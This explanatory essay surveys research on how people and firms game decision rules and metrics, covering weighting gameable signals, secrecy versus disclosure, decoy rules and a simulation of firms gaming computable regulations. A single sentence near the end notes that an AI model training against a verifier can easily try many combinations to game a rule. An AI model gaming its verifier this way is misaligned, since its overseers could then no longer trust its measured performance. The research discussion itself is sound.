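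The theorem assumes that the designer knows how effort turns into signals, that each signal rises with effort at a constant or diminishing rate, and that people choose their effort perfectly. It also concerns one kind of person at a time. Suppose one student earns 5 marks an hour by cheating on the test but only 2.5 by copying homework, and for a classmate these rates are reversed. By our calculation, the first student studies only if the test has 20 to 40 per cent of the weight, and the second only if it has 60 to 80 per cent, so no weighted average gets both to study. Using the lower of the two marks as the grade does, because neither student can raise both marks faster by cheating than by studying. The form of a rule can therefore matter when people differ, though the better rule here is just as easy to state.

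### Work that nobody measures

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, agents put no effort into an activity that raises no signal. Similarly, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, omitted attributes fall to their minimum.

Real employees often care about their work, so rewarding one part of it can do harm by drawing them away from the rest. In their classic 1991 analysis of this problem, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an important task can't be measured, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus for the tasks that can.

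An English eye clinic delayed follow-up appointments to meet its target for new patients. A designer can discourage this by measuring the neglected task too or by weakening the reward for meeting the target.

### Less weight, but rarely none

A weaker reward can also make a rule more accurate when gaming is the only problem. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study a designer who sees one signal and wants to estimate what it would be without gaming. Much as in the Kenyan model, each person shifts the signal by its weight in the rule times their gaming ability, which varies between people.

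In their numerical example, natural level and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally between people. If the designer also sets the best constant, the average squared error is

(1 − weight)² + weight⁴

The first part is the error from ignoring real differences between people, and the second is the error from differences in gaming. The table gives the error we calculated from the formula for each of four weights.

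| Rule | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | 0 | 1.00 |
| Use the weight that fits data without gaming | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refit until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A weight of 1, which fits the original data, is no better than ignoring the signal. Repeated refitting changes the weight to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and it eventually settles at 0.68. This is better than in the three-signal simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, where refitting to the latest data never settled, but 0.68 is still not the best weight.

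At 0.68, the rule makes the best use of the data it produces, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. The gain outweighs the loss until the weight reaches 0.59. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always above zero and lower than any positive weight at which refitting settles, so in this model a designer should never drop a gameable signal altogether.

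The lower weight is hard to maintain. When the weight is 0.59, a new analysis of the data would give 0.74, so an analyst who doesn't allow for gaming will want to raise it. Competition creates the same pressure. A bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose out to rivals that use them fully, even though all the banks would have better data if they did the same. Frankel and Kartik suggest that accuracy may therefore fall as a market becomes more competitive.

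Their advice can reverse if gaming ability is worth having. A college might value the skill and persistence that students use to prepare for an entrance test. If the college in the example wants a mix of the two qualities, we calculate that it should use more than the refitted weight when gaming ability is over 38 per cent of the mix. The advice can also reverse if the designer wants people to raise the signal for its own sake, as when an employer benefits from the output it measures.

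A designer can also correct for gaming that is predictable. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) assumes that everyone faces the same known manipulation costs. Everyone's score then rises by the same amount, so the designer can subtract that amount from the rule's constant term and leave the weights unchanged.

The right correction is different if the cost of manipulation depends on the percentage by which people exaggerate. Large firms then add more to their figures than small ones, so the designer has to lower the weights. Suppose the original data support a weight of 4 on a firm's revenue, and the manipulation cost is 2. The designer can publish a weight of 2. Every firm then reports double its true revenue, so revenue still contributes 4 times its true value to the score.

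In this example, exaggerating benefits none of the firms, but a firm would lose by being the only honest one. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that a statistician who cares only about accuracy will ignore the waste from this exaggeration and choose larger weights than would be best for society.

In *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, Gamba and Hennessy found that a gameable signal should sometimes get *more* weight than the original data support. Suppose borrowers can either leave a figure alone or inflate it by exactly 10 points, at a cost that varies between them. If half of them inflate it, the lender can't tell which half. If the weight is high enough to make everyone inflate it, the lender can subtract 10 from every figure. The extra weight is worthwhile only when the signal is a strong predictor and manipulation has a fixed size. When borrowers could choose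 how much to exaggerate, at a cost that rose with the square of the amount, the best rule was close to the refitted one.

### Spreading the weight

Hennessy and Goodhart's analysis also shows why more signals can help even when none of them is hard to game. The undeserved part of a score grows with the sum of the squared weights. If each signal has a manipulation cost of 2, a weight of 4 on one signal produces 4² ÷ 2, or 8 undeserved points, while four signals with a weight of 1 each produce 2 in total. People's total manipulation costs are also lower. Averaging several models has a similar effect, and the benefit grows as the models differ more.

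The four signals must be about equally informative, and people must have to manipulate each one separately. If a single trick raised all four with the effort of raising one, the undeserved part would be 8 again.

### When secrecy backfires

Keeping a rule secret to prevent gaming can make it less accurate if the designer was counting on people to respond to it. The school's cut-off of 120 books works only because parents with 100 to 119 know how many to buy. Suppose the school keeps the number secret and parents guess 119. Those with 99 to 118 books buy enough to reach 119, and those who already have 119 buy none because they think they are safe. The school turns all their children down, including every deserving child from a home that started with 100 to 119 books.

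Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra error caused by secrecy the "price of opacity". They prove that it can be large even when people's guesses about the rule are nearly right. It can also be negative, because wrong guesses sometimes cancel the rule's mistakes. If the parents had guessed 121, only those with exactly 100 books would have wrongly given up. In tests on loan-request data, the price of opacity was often large, and secrecy could do more harm to people with few social connections, because they have fewer friends' results to learn from.

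The Kenyan experiment seems to contradict this, since disclosure raised the error of its standard rules by 23 per cent. But those rules made no allowance for gaming, so they did not depend on people responding correctly. Payments also changed gradually with each signal, so a slightly wrong guess about a weight would change a payment only slightly, whereas a small mistake near a sharp cut-off can decide the whole outcome. The price of opacity is therefore a concern mainly for secret thresholds that designers have already tightened to allow for gaming.

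Secrecy can also lead to more mistakes when the rule keeps changing. Colleges often publish past cut-offs, so applicants can respond to earlier rules even if the current one is secret. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) analyse applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule has a fraction γ of the weight of the rule that followed it. In some worst cases, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The result compares worst cases with and without disclosure, and an ordinary sequence of applicants might cause far fewer mistakes.

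A designer may even benefit from disclosing a signal that people can easily fake. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, consider an employer that uses two signals to find talented workers. One, such as a training course, makes people more productive. The other, such as the web browser an applicant uses, is only correlated with talent. While the browser signal is secret, talented applicants stand out without much training. Once the employer discloses it, everyone switches browser and the signal becomes useless. Talented applicants then have to take more training to stand out, and the employer may gain more from their training than it loses in predictive accuracy.

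In most cases where the employer prefers disclosure, the workers would prefer secrecy, because they pay for the training. The argument also requires the employer to have at least one signal that improves performance. A lender that scores people only by their texting habits has no such signal.

### Announcing several possible rules

A designer can also disclose part of a rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) study decision-makers who announce several possible rules and privately choose one. For example, a firm might tell applicants that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. An applicant who wants to be sure of passing has to prepare for both, which is easier for someone already good at both.

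One test of the idea used synthetic data in which three straight lines determined who deserved acceptance, but the decision-maker's rule could use only one line. A rule designed without considering gaming was right for 62.9 per cent of people after they had responded to it, compared with 88.4 per cent for a fully disclosed rule designed to account for gaming. Accuracy rose to 94.5 per cent when the decision-maker announced two possible rules, and to 99.2 per cent with three.

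In the last case, the decision-maker always applied the same rule, and the other two were decoys. People changed their signals only if they could satisfy all three rules. The decoys therefore discouraged undeserving people who could have satisfied the real rule but not all three, while many deserving people could still satisfy them all.

The test favours ambiguity in two ways. First, Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people always plan for the worst case. An applicant willing to gamble might satisfy only the most likely rule, and the decoys would not prevent this. Second, the disclosed rules were limited to one line, although three lines had determined who deserved acceptance. A disclosed rule that used three lines might therefore have achieved part of the improvement.

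Hikri and Rosenfeld also prove that hiding the cut-off while publishing the weights can't raise the best attainable accuracy above what would be possible without gaming. In their tests, accuracy was usually highest at an intermediate level of ambiguity, because too much uncertainty also stops deserving people from making the changes they need.

This does not conflict with the results of Ghalme and colleagues, because the designer in their main model doesn't know what people will guess. In Hikri and Rosenfeld's model, the designer chooses exactly what people know and can therefore predict what they will do.

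### How often gaming is a real threat

Organisations often refuse to disclose a rule on the grounds that people would game it. Two law professors, Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that this threat is often exaggerated and can serve as cover for biased or careless rules. They say that disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming only under four conditions:

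- The proxy is imperfect enough to leave room for gaming.
- The disclosed signals are ones that people can change.
- Changing them is worth the cost.
- The change raises the score without making the person more deserving.

Sending extra texts in Nairobi met all four conditions. Age and past convictions don't meet the second condition, so disclosing their weights creates little risk of gaming. Cofone and Strandburg add that a designer can nearly always disclose some things safely, such as its choice of training data or its error rates for different groups. The designer can also show the sensitive parts to an auditor instead of the public.

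The test is useful, but it mainly covers the people being judged. In Colombia, local officials altered records on a large scale, so a fair assessment has to cover everyone who can alter a signal.

Cofone and Strandburg also think that rules with many variables are harder to game, because people can't easily tell which combination of changes would help and would struggle to make all the changes needed. This is plausible for a loan applicant who gets only a few attempts. The argument is weaker when it is easy to try many combinations, as it is for an AI model training against a verifier.

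### Firms and regulators that learn

Governments have begun to write some regulations as computer code so that firms can check automatically whether they comply. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) used a simulation to test whether this also helps firms find the legal limit. Each simulated market had 80 firms, which learned by trial and error how much risk to take and copied profitable rivals. The study measured the share of firms just inside the limit and, on an index, the harm to consumers.

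The simulation included a regulator that used reinforcement learning to work out when to tighten or relax the limit and how often to audit. The table compares this regulator with fixed rules and with two sets of updating rules that He wrote by hand. The last column is an index of how much the regulator changed the rules.

| Regulation | Firms just inside the limit | Harm | Rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
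| Ambiguous, fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 | 0 |
| Computable, fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 | 0 |
| Computable, ordinary updates | 40.9% | 0.194 | 0.24 |
| Computable, learned regulator | 38.2% | 0.183 | 3.11 |
| Computable, anti-gaming design | 38.0% | 0.177 | 0.20 |

The simulation was designed to separate a real change in conduct from a clearer measurement of it. Making the fixed rule computable moved more firms close to the limit and raised harm by about 15 per cent. The share of firms that appeared to be near the limit rose much more than the share that actually was, from 28.1 to 40.3 per cent, so a regulator who relied on the measured figures would have overestimated the change in conduct.

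These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for any real industry. He chose the costs and harms of each strategy and assumed that firms copy one another more readily when rules are computable, so some of the extra gaming follows from his assumptions. Computable rules may also prevent honest mistakes, which is one of the main reasons for writing them.

The learned regulator did better than ordinary updates, but it changed the rules about 13 times as much, which would make them hard for real firms to follow. The anti-gaming design did slightly better on harm with far fewer changes. It varied the audits at random, without using more of them on average, and added a check on actual harm to consumers, although its harm data were noisy and partly delayed.

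In a smaller set of runs, removing the check on harm raised the harm index from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random variation raised it only to 0.179. Most of the benefit therefore came from the harm check, an extra signal closer to the goal that the learned regulator's audits did not use. He adds that the learned regulator may have had too little training and that its reward left out some of what matters in a regulator's work, so an improved version might close the gap.
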